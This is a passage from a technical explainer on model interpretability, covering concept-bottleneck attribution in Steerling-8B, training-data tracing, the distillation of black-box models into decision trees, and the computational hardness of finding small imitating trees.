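The first part, *k̂*, is a weighted sum of the embeddings of the labelled concepts. The second, *û*, is the same for about 100,000 further concepts that the model finds for itself, and ε is the residual. The score of token *y* is the product of *h* with a list of weights *W*_y, so it splits in the same way:

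$$\text{score}(y)=\hat{k}\cdot W_y+\hat{u}\cdot W_y+\varepsilon\cdot W_y.$$

Each of the first two terms splits further into one contribution per concept. The finished model uses at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts for each token. If the score for "olive" were 10, a reader might see that the concept "Mediterranean cuisine" contributed 4 of those 10 points.

The sum is exact because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. It would be exact even if the concepts contributed almost nothing, so their share matters more. The two groups of concepts, including those with no human label during training, together made up 87.6% of the total size of the contributions on average. Madsen and colleagues tried removing the residual, but the model performed worse, so they kept it. They don't claim that the whole model is understandable. The network that computes *h*, and thereby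 the strength of each concept, remains a black box.

### What the concept layer costs

The concept layer accounts for about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. If the list of concepts stays fixed as models get larger, the layer grows more slowly than the rest of the model, so Madsen and colleagues calculate that its share would fall below 1% in the largest models. They also hope to reach millions of concepts, which would raise the share again.

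To find out whether the concept layer reduces performance more in larger models, they trained models with and without it over a thousandfold range of computing power. They conclude that performance still improves with scale as usual, but is offset by a small, fixed amount. Four measures of interpretability, including the concepts' share of the score, also improved with scale. The smallest models distort the comparison somewhat, because the concept layer made up as much as 89% of their parameters. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much computing power as the largest of these experiments. Its error was slightly higher than the trend predicted (2.72 against 2.61), and the concepts' share was slightly lower.

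Madsen and colleagues also compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size, most of which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks for the base models and on six for the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Base | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
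| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues report that the base model comes within about 10% of its peers' average, but it is 23% below the best of them. The instruction-following version is about 26% below its peers' average. These models differ in training data, methods and computing power, so the gaps do not measure how much the concept layer itself lowers performance. All the peers are also small, older models, so the comparison does not show how an interpretable model would perform against today's best models.

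### How Steerling-8B finds training text

Steerling-8B can also display training text beside its output. This feature works separately from the concept layer. Before anyone uses the model, Guide Labs prepares an index:

1. Divide the training text into about 11 billion chunks, typically of 150 tokens for web pages and 256 for mathematics and code.
2. Use a different, much smaller model, a version of Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, to turn each chunk into an embedding of 1,024 numbers.
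3. Compress the embeddings to 64 bytes each and store them in a searchable index, which takes up about 808 gigabytes.

The search starts after Steerling-8B has written its answer:

1. Divide the answer into chunks and run each one through Steerling-8B again.
2. Average the model's internal numbers over the tokens of the chunk, which gives a list of 4,096 numbers.
3. Convert that list into 1,024 numbers with a small extra network, the "transducer". Its training rewards it for matching the embedding that the smaller model would give the same chunk.
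4. Search the index for the closest embeddings and show the corresponding chunks.

The text shown fails the deletion test, because Guide Labs could erase the whole index without changing any answer. Madsen and colleagues explain this under the heading "Similarity not causation", although they elsewhere call the method a proxy for influence.

The method also does not meet their own weaker standard. Retrieval is meaningful, they argue, if the similarity scores reflect the model's own representation, which is guaranteed when the encoder used for retrieval also feeds the prediction. That guarantee does not apply to Steerling-8B, because a different model produced the index and the transducer only approximates its embeddings.

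Madsen and colleagues searched for 1,000 chunks that were already in the index, and the chunk's own entry was among the top ten results in 96.8% of the searches. The compressed index therefore works well as a search engine, but the test doesn't show whether the passages found for a newly written answer support it, let alone whether they influenced it.

A passage on the right topic may not contain the fact in question. *DataDignity*, by Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, tests for this with 3,537 fake Wikipedia-style articles, written so that the source of each answer is known. It also includes decoys that stay on the same topic but leave out the answer. A search tool that ranks the decoys as highly as the real source has failed to distinguish the evidence from other text on the topic. The same check would suit Steerling-8B, because its retrieval tends to favour chunks that share concepts with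 the output.

### Matching the exact words

Other tools look for the same words instead of similar meanings. OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), built at the Allen Institute for AI and elsewhere, finds passages in the training data that match parts of a model's output word for word. It uses a suffix array, an index of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. Looking up a phrase is then like looking up a word in a dictionary, and it stays fast even for trillions of tokens. The tool finds the longest matches and ranks the documents containing them by word overlap.

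OLMoTrace also fails the deletion test, since the model generated its answer without using the index. But a reader can easily check an exact match, which proves that the words were in the training data. A match is much better evidence that the model memorised the text if it is a long, unusual sentence that occurs in only one document. A common expression may occur in thousands of documents, any or none of which influenced the output.

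Small changes in wording can keep a tracing tool from finding the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code after renaming the variables. The tool did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. In longer snippets, each new name broke the match into short fragments that many documents share. Beyond 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a rival method on a measure of how highly the true source was ranked. Finding no match is therefore weak evidence that the model wrote something original.

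### Estimating the effect of removal

Influence functions estimate how the output would change if the developer removed a text from the training data and trained the model again. An influential text need not resemble the output, and the model need not retrieve it. Retraining once per text is usually impossible, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains, so the method estimates the effect from how giving that text slightly more weight would shift the network's parameters. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites studies of language models in which these estimates corresponded only weakly to the real effects of changing the data. *Under the Influence* (2026) warns that a high score may also reflect a feature that merely accompanies the one of interest. Checking the estimates by retraining takes a lot of computation, about 5,700 GPU-hours for *Where's the Indirect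 Evidence?* (2026).

The result can also depend on the method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that one family of methods may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. In a dispute over whose text a model used, both sides should therefore agree on the method before they see its results.

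## Replacing a black box with a tree that imitates it

Running a decision tree on a network's embeddings explains only the last step of the network's calculation. In distillation, the tree (the "student") instead learns to reproduce the outputs of the network (the "teacher") from the original features. Its tests can therefore use facts that people understand, such as income and debt. Building the tree requires only the teacher's outputs, so the method also works on a secret model if the owner lets outsiders query it.

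### The procedure

Distillation has five steps:

1. Choose the inputs. They can be the teacher's training examples, other real cases or artificial ones.
2. Run the teacher on each input and record its output as the label. This step ignores the true labels.
3. Fit the student to the recorded labels, usually with a limit on its size.
4. Measure fidelity on fresh inputs that played no part in step 3.
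5. Inspect the inputs on which they disagree and look for what those inputs have in common.

Vidal and Ferry write the aim of step 3 as finding the student *g* that minimises

$$L(g,f)+\lambda R(g),$$

where *L* measures how far *g* departs from the teacher *f*, *R* measures the size of *g*, and λ sets the price of size. This is the score that programs for optimal trees already minimise, with the teacher's outputs in place of the true labels, so those programs can also search for the best student.

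For an example, suppose the lender's 3-nearest-neighbour model, in the original units, is a black box that we can only query. For the eight stored borrowers, it predicts "repaid" for 1, 2 and 3 and "default" for the rest. Borrower 4 did repay, but borrowers 7 and 8 outvote that borrower's own file. A student with a single test, whether debt is at most 2.5, reproduces all eight predictions. Five new people then apply:

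| Income | Debt | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | 2.8 | repaid | default |
| 3.0 | 2.4 | default | repaid |
| 4.5 | 1.5 | repaid | repaid |
| 2.5 | 3.5 | default | default |
| 3.5 | 5.0 | default | default |

Fidelity is 100% on the inputs that the student learned from but 60% on the fresh ones. Both disagreements are close to the student's threshold. They occur because the student uses a single test of debt, while the debt at which the teacher's prediction changes rises with income. A few more queries show that this debt is about 23,000 for someone who earns 30,000 and about 35,000 for someone who earns 44,000.

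### Two uses for a student

The lender can stop using the teacher and make its decisions with the student. An applicant's path through the tree is then a faithful explanation, because the tree made the decision. The student is now judged by how accurately it predicts who repays, and its fidelity no longer matters because the teacher was only a training aid. The lender gains from distillation only if the student is more accurate than a tree of the same size trained directly on the true labels.

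Alternatively, the lender can keep using the teacher to make decisions and show the student's path beside each one. This preserves the teacher's accuracy, but the explanations are post-hoc and can contradict the decisions. For example, the first applicant in the table would get the loan along with a path that ends in "default". The lender therefore has to run both models and withhold the path when their predictions differ.

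Vidal and Ferry also describe a compromise, the hybrid model. A simple model decides the cases in one region of the data, and a black box decides the rest. Applicants in the simple model's region get a faithful explanation, and the developer can report what share of applicants fall in that region.

### TREPAN

In 1995, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented TREPAN, an algorithm that describes a trained network by a tree. It addresses a weakness of ordinary tree growing, which is that each split leaves fewer examples for the splits below it. A network can label any number of inputs, so TREPAN creates more wherever it needs them:

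1. Label the training examples with the network.
2. Pick the leaf where a further split could raise fidelity most. The algorithm scores each leaf by the share of inputs that reach it, multiplied by the share of those on which tree and network disagree.
3. Collect at least 1,000 inputs that pass every test on the path to that leaf. If there are too few training examples, draw a random value for each feature from its distribution in the training data, subject to those tests, and query the network for the label.
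4. Choose the split that best separates the network's labels.
5. Repeat until almost all the inputs at every leaf have the same label, or until the tree reaches its size limit, which was 15 tests in the experiments.

Under the rule in step 2, a leaf that receives 10% of the inputs and is wrong on half of them scores 0.05. It comes before a leaf that receives 40% and is wrong on a tenth of them, which scores 0.04.

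A TREPAN test can combine several conditions. For instance, an applicant might pass a test by meeting at least two of three conditions: owning a home, having a permanent job and never having defaulted. Such tests keep the tree small but take longer to read. On a task of finding the parts of DNA that code for proteins, TREPAN's trees averaged 10 tests with 36 conditions in total. C4.5, a standard program that learned from the true labels, used 155 tests of one condition each.

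The table gives Craven and Shavlik's results on examples held back from training.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The imitating trees were more accurate than those built by C4.5 on all four tasks, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. This supports using the tree in place of the network when a readable model is essential. If the network stays in use, the tree may be a poor guide to its predictions. On promoters, the tree was only three points less accurate than the network but gave a different prediction in one case in seven. All the networks were very small by current standards,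 with at most 40 units in a single hidden layer.

*A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) lists several successors to TREPAN. One grows a CART tree from TREPAN's artificial examples, and another first removes unimportant inputs from the network. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) uses the same idea to study gender bias in classifiers built on the language model BERT. Its algorithm, TREPAC, derives the number of queries from a statistical guarantee instead of using a fixed minimum.

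### Soft decision trees

TREPAN records only the network's top label, called the hard label. Most networks also give a probability for every label, and a student model can learn from those probabilities. For a messy handwritten digit, the hard label may be "3" while the probabilities are 0.6 for "3" and 0.4 for "8", which shows that the case was close.

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, trained a tree on a mixture of such probabilities and the true labels. Each test in a soft tree gives a probability of going right instead of a definite answer. At node *i*, that probability is

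$$p_i(x)=\sigma\bigl(\beta(x\cdot w_i+b_i)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

where *x* is the image as a list of pixel values, *w*ᵢ is a list of weights with one for each pixel, *b*ᵢ is a constant and a larger β makes the test more decisive. If the expression inside σ is 2, the image goes right with probability 0.88. If the next node sends it right with probability 0.75, the leaf at the end of those two branches has a probability of 0.88 × 0.75 = 0.66. Every leaf holds a fixed set of probabilities for the ten digits.

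Frosst and Hinton predict from the most probable leaf alone. Averaging over all the leaves was slightly more accurate, but it would make every node in the tree part of the explanation. They choose the tree's size in advance and adjust all its weights together, whereas CART chooses one split at a time. The table gives the accuracy on test data.

| Task | Soft tree, true labels only | Soft tree, distilled | Teacher |
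|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect Four positions | 78.63% | 80.60% | – |
| Capital letters | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% |

Distillation closed about half the gap between the tree and the network on digits but only about a sixth on letters. Even on digits, the distilled tree made four times as many errors as the network.

Frosst and Hinton propose using the tree itself to make predictions, so the path each input takes through it is a faithful explanation. It is less clear whether people can read that path. The digit tree has eight levels, and each test weighs all 784 pixels, so one path involves more than 6,000 weights. A developer can display each test's weights as an image, and some of these images make sense. In a smaller tree, one test separates 3 from 8 by checking for ink in the two places where it would close the open side of a 3.

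More recent work has tried to match the teacher more closely without adding tests. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) distilled a heating controller into soft trees with 3 to 31 tests. Trees that grew step by step, with more tests on some branches than on others, came closer to the teacher's performance than full trees of the same size, provided they had enough tests. Their training was also more stable; in a full tree, every change near the top alters what the nodes below have to learn.

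### Choosing inputs and features

Real cases show how the student will behave in practice, but too few may lie near the points where the teacher's answer changes. Artificial cases are unlimited but can be unrealistic. Because TREPAN draws each feature separately, it could produce an 18-year-old with 30 years of work experience, and a small tree may waste tests on such cases. Frosst and Hinton suggest using real unlabelled data where it exists, and otherwise a generative model that produces realistic cases.

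The choice is harder when decisions follow one another, as in driving or in a game. One wrong move can put the student in a situation the teacher never encountered, so the student has no training data for it. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) cites a bound on the resulting harm. If the student errs in a share ε of the teacher's situations, the extra harm over *T* decisions can reach *T*²ε, so ten times as many decisions can cause a hundred times as much harm.

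An earlier method, VIPER, deals with this by running the student, recording what the teacher would do in each situation the student reaches, and retraining the student on those actions. Li and colleagues object that the tree then partly reflects situations the teacher would never reach. They use only situations the teacher reaches, but give more weight to the errors that would do the most damage.

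How well a tree imitates a black box also depends on its features. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) used trees to imitate the networks that control a team of simulated drones. Trees that tested the drones' 14 raw measurements matched 78.2% of the networks' decisions. With 50 features that Farooq and Iqbal designed, such as the distance to the nearest target and the messages from nearby drones, the trees matched 97.9% of 20,000 fresh decisions. Each tree had about 1,800 leaves, so for human readers they extracted small parts of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to likely collisions.

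They also carried out step 5 carefully. Of the disagreements, 68% occurred where at least three other drones were within communication range, and only 7% where another drone was close enough to risk a collision. They then ran the original networks through 10,000 simulated missions. Drones collided in 0.2% of missions, close to the 0.3% calculated from the trees, but captured all the targets in 48.2%, compared with 43.8% for the trees. A mission can last 200 steps, so at a disagreement rate of 2.1%, each drone's network and tree could disagree about four times per mission. Properties that depend on a long sequence of decisions therefore need to be checked separately on the teacher.

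Hand-designed features can make a student model seem to reveal more than it does. In *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification*, Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub (2026) trained models to tell whether a fifth-degree equation has one, three or five real solutions. Using only the equation's coefficients, a network reached a balanced accuracy of 84.3% and a tree reached 59.9%. The tree reached 84.2% when it was also given the number of times the curve's height changes sign from one turning point to the next.

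Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub then trained a network on 63 designed features, including this count, and distilled it into a tree with 98.9% fidelity. The tree's rule is short and relies almost entirely on the count. But people had designed that feature, and the network that worked from the coefficients did nearly as well without it. The tree's rule can't explain how that network did so. Further tests suggested that the network had learned a smooth approximation rather than a counting rule.

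### One tree or several

Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* that a single tree simple enough to understand is unlikely to match a network on every input. But fitting a separate simple model around each input leaves people unsure whether the explanation for one patient applies to a similar patient. Wu and colleagues propose one tree per region, where the regions are categories people already use, such as patients who have just had surgery and those who have not.

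They also train the network to be easier to imitate, by penalising it according to the average number of tests a case passes through in the tree that imitates the network. Adding up this penalty over all regions made the network trivial in the simple regions and left it complicated in others, so at each step they penalise only the few most complicated regions.

A developer can also shorten the tree afterwards. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) distils a network into a tree, prunes it and uses the number of leaves to measure its interpretability. Pruning changes the tree, so the developer has to measure fidelity again.

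### Born-again trees

If the teacher is a forest, a single tree can give the same output for every input. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) calls this a born-again tree. The term comes from a 1996 paper by Breiman and Shang, who aimed only for similar accuracy.

The method works because a forest's output can change only at a threshold in one of its trees. The forest of three lending trees described earlier has debt thresholds of 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 and an income threshold of 5.4. Together they divide all possible applicants into eight boxes. The table shows how many of the three trees vote "repaid" in each box.

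| | Debt up to 2.0 | 2.0 to 2.5 | 2.5 to 3.0 | Above 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income up to 5.4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Income above 5.4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The algorithm then finds the smallest tree by dynamic programming, which GOSDT also uses. If all the boxes in a block *B* have the same majority vote, one leaf is enough and the depth *D*(*B*) is 0. Otherwise the algorithm considers splitting the block at each threshold inside it:

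$$D(B)=\min_{\text{splits}}\Bigl[\,1+\max\bigl(D(B_{\text{left}}),\,D(B_{\text{right}})\bigr)\Bigr].$$

In this example, the imitating tree has three leaves, compared with nine in the forest. Like the tree that CART grew from all eight borrowers, it first tests whether debt is at most 2.5 and then whether income is at most 5.4.

Real forests usually produce larger trees. Vidal and colleagues tested six datasets with forests of ten trees, none more than three levels deep.

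| Model | Average number of leaves |
|---|---|
| Forest, all ten trees together | 51.2 |
| Born-again tree with the fewest levels | 567.0 |
| Born-again tree with the fewest leaves | 227.1 |
| Born-again tree with the fewest levels, after pruning | 32.8 |

The smallest exact trees ranged from 12 leaves on one dataset to 890 on another. Many of their tests only separate boxes that contain no training examples, including impossible combinations such as a pregnant man. Pruning those tests changed average accuracy from 80.4% to 80.3%, but the pruned tree is no longer guaranteed to match the forest's output on every input. As a compromise, Vidal and Ferry mention requiring identical outputs only for plausible inputs.

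Finding the smallest born-again tree is NP-hard, and so is checking whether a given tree matches a forest on every input. Minimising the number of leaves took four minutes on average and 23 minutes on the slowest dataset. A faster version took 0.3 seconds and produced trees that still match the forest exactly but are about a fifth larger.

A lender can replace its forest with an exact born-again tree without losing accuracy, and the path followed through the tree is then the actual reason for each decision. If the lender keeps the forest, each path still gives conditions that guarantee the forest's output, although some of those conditions may be redundant. Vidal and colleagues consider such exact copies generally unachievable for neural networks.

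### What a fidelity figure means

With 95% fidelity, one prediction in twenty comes with an explanation of a different answer. But the figure is itself an estimate from a sample. If a test on 300 fresh cases finds 15 disagreements, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 3% and 8%. Finding none does not prove that the models always agree. If the true rate of disagreement is *p*, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent cases is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

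$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.01,$$

so at 95% confidence the true rate is below about 1%. A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of cases, which shows that a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 cases without a disagreement. The calculation applies only if the test cases are a random sample of those the lender will meet.

A student can have high overall fidelity and still fail on the cases that matter most. If the teacher refuses 5% of applicants, a student that approves everyone has 95% fidelity but gets every refusal wrong. The problem was milder with the fifth-degree equations, where the tree agreed with the network on 98.9% of them but had a balanced accuracy 2.4 points lower. If the disagreements had been equally common for all three answers, the difference could not have exceeded 1.1 points, so they must have been more common for the rarer answers.

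The lender should therefore report fidelity separately for approvals and refusals. *ReasonX* (2026) estimates fidelity for each leaf, as the probability that the black box makes the same prediction as the leaf. The lender could print that number beside the path, so an applicant in a leaf with 70% fidelity would know to treat the explanation with caution.

The result also depends on what counts as a match. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) distilled a network that switches connections in an electricity grid. A tree with 100 leaves agreed with the network's first choice in 78.3% of test situations, and agreement rose to 99.9% on a looser measure based on the top three choices. A forest with about 190,000 nodes agreed on the first choice in only 63.3% of situations, so a larger model doesn't always imitate the network more closely.

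### The same answers for different reasons

Rudin's rearrest example showed that an imitator can match a model's predictions while using the wrong features. The same could happen to the lender if customers with large debts also tend to hold many credit cards. The student might then test the number of cards while the teacher uses debt. A customer who followed the student's explanation might cancel some cards, which would not change the teacher's decision.

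Chlenski and colleagues found a much wider gap between language models' agreement on answers and on reasons when they deleted single words instead of sentences. The median squared correlation was 0.719 for the models' preferences between answers and 0.168 for the effects of deleting a word. Because of the caveats mentioned earlier, these numbers don't carry over to distillation, but the same test can be used there.

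Chlenski and colleagues also examined when one model can substitute for another. They used Qwen 2.5-14B, whose internals are public, to predict which sentence of a passage most influenced GPT-4o. In the top third of questions, ranked by how strongly a single sentence supported Qwen's answer, the predictions were correct 82% of the time, compared with 63% for counting shared words. On the other questions, they were correct 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not indicate when these predictions would be correct.

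A developer can test whether a student relies on the same features as its teacher by varying one feature at a time and checking whether both predictions change. In the lending case, changing only the number of cards would alter the student's prediction but not the teacher's. TREPAN's unrealistic inputs also help because drawing each feature separately breaks the link between debt and cards, so a student that relied on the wrong one would have lower fidelity.

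### Imitations written by a language model

The student can also be a formula written by a language model. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained models to predict death or disability after a stroke and had GPT-6 Astra examine 32 versions of them. GPT-6 Astra could give a model any patient data and see its prediction, but not its inner workings. For each model, it wrote a formula that adds up terms for single features, such as age, and for pairs of features.

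Liu and Yang used *R*², which is 1 for a perfect match, to compare the formulas' risk scores with the models' own scores for later patients. GPT-6 Astra's formulas averaged 0.976, and an analyst's formulas, fitted by a standard method, averaged 0.959. For a patient whose risk is near 50%, the typical error was about 3 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra's formulas and 5 for the analyst's. Neural networks were the hardest to imitate, and giving GPT-6 Astra the weights of two of them barely helped.

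The closer formulas were also three times as long, with a median of 128 terms against 42. Nobody can work through 128 terms in a reasonable time, so these formulas fail Lipton's test of simulatability. They may also be closer partly because they are longer, since Liu and Yang did not compare formulas of equal length.

They also tested whether the audits identified what the models were doing. They had planted a flaw in 24 of the models, for instance by reversing the effect of a known risk factor. GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits, and a script written for the purpose found it in all 24 models. But of the problems GPT-6 Astra reported that a program could check, 15% were not in the model, so each report needs to be checked against the model's predictions.

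An accurate description of a model can also include chance patterns that the model learned. In the models without planted flaws, GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships, such as one feature changing the effect of another. Only 11% of them held in later patients, compared with 6% of relationships chosen at random.

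## How large the imitation must be and how long it takes to find

Imitating a black box closely can be difficult for three reasons. The student model may need more leaves or stored examples than anyone could read, finding it may take too much computation, and the search may need too many real-world inputs. Avoiding one of these problems doesn't guarantee avoiding the others. Some networks have a small exact copy that is very hard to find, while for others every accurate copy is enormous.

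### A function that no small tree can copy

The hall light described earlier was on when exactly one of its two switches was up. With *n* switches, the corresponding rule is that the light is on when an odd number of them are up. This function is known as parity, and an exact tree for it needs 2ⁿ leaves:

1. Suppose a path reaches a leaf without testing one of the switches.
2. Take any setting of the switches that follows this path and flip the untested switch. The new setting reaches the same leaf, so the tree gives it the same label.
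3. Flipping one switch always changes the light, so the tree is wrong about one of the two settings.
4. An exact tree must therefore test every switch on every path. Each leaf then holds a single setting, and there are 2ⁿ settings.

A decision tree needs 1,048,576 leaves to determine whether an odd number of 20 switches are up. A neural network needs only 20 hidden units. Unit *j* outputs 1 if at least *j* switches are up and 0 otherwise, and the last layer adds the outputs of the odd-numbered units and subtracts those of the even-numbered ones. If three switches are up, the result is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and if four are up, it is 0.

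Allowing some errors makes the tree only slightly smaller. If all settings are equally common, a leaf that doesn't test every switch is right on exactly half of its settings. A tree with 90% fidelity therefore needs a separate leaf for at least 80% of the settings, which is more than 838,000 leaves.

In *Open Problem*, Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022) mention two types of model that can be exponentially smaller than trees. One is the branching program, a tree whose branches can rejoin. For parity, it only has to track whether the count so far is odd, so 39 tests are enough for 20 switches. The other is a tree whose tests can weigh several features at once, such as whether at least ten switches are up. For the same parity problem, it needs 21 leaves and at most five tests per path. Neither is as easy to read as an ordinary small tree. A path through the branching program still has 20 tests,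 and weighted tests are hard to follow when the weights differ, as they did in Frosst and Hinton's soft trees.

### Sloping boundaries

Parity is an extreme case, but trees also have trouble with much simpler rules. Suppose a lender's network refuses anyone whose debt exceeds their income. Debt and income both run from 0 to 1, and applicants are spread evenly over the unit square. The boundary between the two decisions is the square's diagonal. A tree that tests one feature at a time can only approximate this diagonal with a staircase.

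Divide income into *m* columns of equal width and give each column its own debt threshold. The diagonal rises by 1/*m* across a column, and the best threshold is halfway up. The diagonal and the threshold then enclose two small triangles, whose short sides are both 1/(2*m*). These triangles contain the applicants that the tree gets wrong. Over all *m* columns, their share of the square is

$$m\times 2\times\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{2m}\right)^{2}=\frac{1}{4m}.$$

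Reducing the error to 1% takes 25 columns with two leaves each, so the tree has 50 leaves. Reducing it to 0.1% takes 500 leaves. The paths stay short, since five tests are enough to find one of 25 columns and a sixth compares the debt with that column's threshold. But a person would struggle to take in the whole tree, and its many thresholds obscure a rule that fits in one sentence.

A better feature removes the problem. If the lender adds debt minus income to the table, one test on that column reproduces the network exactly. The features that Farooq and Iqbal designed helped their trees imitate the drone networks for a similar reason.

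### How many reference points a nearest-neighbour student needs

A nearest-neighbour student with *k* = 1 stores reference points that the teacher has labelled. The diagonal boundary needs only two points, one with an income of 0.4 and a debt of 0.6, and the other with these values reversed. The inputs equally far from both lie exactly on the diagonal. Nearest neighbours can therefore easily imitate some teachers that are awkward for a tree to imitate.

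In the worst case, however, the number of reference points grows exponentially with the number of features. One example is a teacher that labels inputs in a chessboard pattern with squares of side 0.1, giving one label to the black squares and the other to the white ones. The inputs closest to a reference point form a convex region, so a straight line between any two of them stays inside it. A region that covered parts of two black squares would also cover part of a white one, so each square needs its own reference point.

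With two features, the board has 100 squares. With ten features, the same grid has ten billion cells, so an exact student needs at least that many reference points. An exact tree needs at least that many leaves, because leaves are convex too. A network with 180 hidden units can compute the ten-feature pattern. The first 90 units count how many grid lines the input has crossed, and the other 90 compute the parity of that count.

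Real data rarely fills all ten dimensions, and its labels rarely alternate so regularly. Tan and colleagues needed only three prototypes to match a boosted model's accuracy on breast cancer data. The number of reference points needed depends on how often the teacher's label changes where real cases occur, and the lender can only find that out by trying.

### Finding the smallest tree is hard even with queries

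Even when a small exact tree exists, finding the smallest one from labelled data alone is NP-hard. In distillation we can also query the teacher on any input, but Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) proved in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* that the problem remains NP-hard.

The proof by Koch and colleagues uses vertex cover, a known hard problem. Given a map of towns and roads, the task is to choose as few towns as possible so that every road has a chosen town on at least one end. For each map, the proof defines a function with one yes-or-no feature per town. The function equals 1 if the towns marked "yes" are exactly the two ends of a road.

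If a few towns touch every road (a small vertex cover), a tree can test those towns first and output 0 if none of them is marked. On a map where every road leads to one central town, one test settles every input in which that town is unmarked. A small cover therefore allows a smaller tree. Koch and colleagues enlarge the function so that this effect outweighs the rest of the tree, and we can then tell from the size of the smallest tree whether a small cover exists. A fast method for finding smallest trees would thus solve vertex cover quickly.

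The proof covers an algorithm that receives a full description of the function as a larger decision tree. Queries don't help this algorithm because it can already work out every answer. The difficulty is choosing the order of the tests, so having the teacher's weights is not enough to make the search easy.

Even if a lender accepts a tree somewhat larger than necessary, finding one within any constant factor of the smallest size is also NP-hard, whether the factor is 2 or 100. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024) proved this in *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning*. They first establish a small gap between the sizes that an algorithm would have to tell apart, then combine several copies of the function by parity, which multiplies the sizes. If the gap were 1%, 70 copies would give a factor of about two, since 1.01⁷⁰ ≈ 2.

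Both results hold even if the tree is allowed a small, fixed error rate. But they concern worst-case functions and input distributions, and a lender's network may be easier to imitate.

### The fastest known algorithms

The table compares algorithms for finding a tree when the target has *n* yes-or-no features and some tree of size *s* matches it exactly. "Uniform" means the guarantee is for the case where all combinations of feature values are equally common. *O* notation omits constant factors.

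| Algorithm | Running time | Size of the tree found | Inputs | Uses queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming | $2^{O(n)}$ | $s$ | any | no |
| Ehrenfeucht and Haussler, 1989 | $n^{O(\log s)}$ | $n^{O(\log s)}$ | any | no |
| Mehta and Raghavan, 2002 | $n^{O(\log s)}$ | $s$ | uniform | no |
| Blanc and colleagues, 2020 | $\mathrm{poly}(n)\cdot s^{O(\log s)}$ | $s^{O(\log s)}$ | uniform | yes |
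| Blanc and colleagues, 2021 | $\mathrm{poly}(n)\cdot s^{O(\log\log s)}$ | $s$ | uniform | yes |

The last improvement is large. For a tree of size 1,024, ignoring the hidden constants, *s* to the power log *s* is about 10³⁰, while *s* to the power log log *s* is about 10¹⁰.

The two query algorithms choose tests by influence, which is how often flipping a feature changes the output. Measuring influence requires queries, because the data may not contain the same input with and without the feature flipped. Choosing by influence would have solved the hall light problem immediately, because flipping either switch always changes the light (an influence of 1) and flipping darkness never does (an influence of 0). CART chose darkness because it used only information about which facts occurred together in the data.

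The 2020 algorithm is greedy and always tests the most influential feature first. *Properly learning decision trees in almost polynomial time* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) presents the newer algorithm, which tries several of the most influential features at each step. This works because any tree can be pruned, with little loss of accuracy, until every feature it still tests is influential at the point in the tree where it is tested.

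In 2022, Blanc and colleagues asked whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for uniform inputs. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (July 2026) still relies on their 2021 algorithm for learning trees with queries.

*Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (Moakhar, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the assumption of uniform inputs. It analyses the greedy method for features that are independent but not equally likely to be "yes" or "no", and bounds the size of the greedy tree in terms of the depth of the best tree. The bound is very loose for small trees. If the best tree has eight leaves, all at depth three, and we allow 10% error, the bound guarantees only that the greedy tree has at most about 8 trillion leaves. The analysis also requires independent features, and income and debt are unlikely to be independent in a lender's data.

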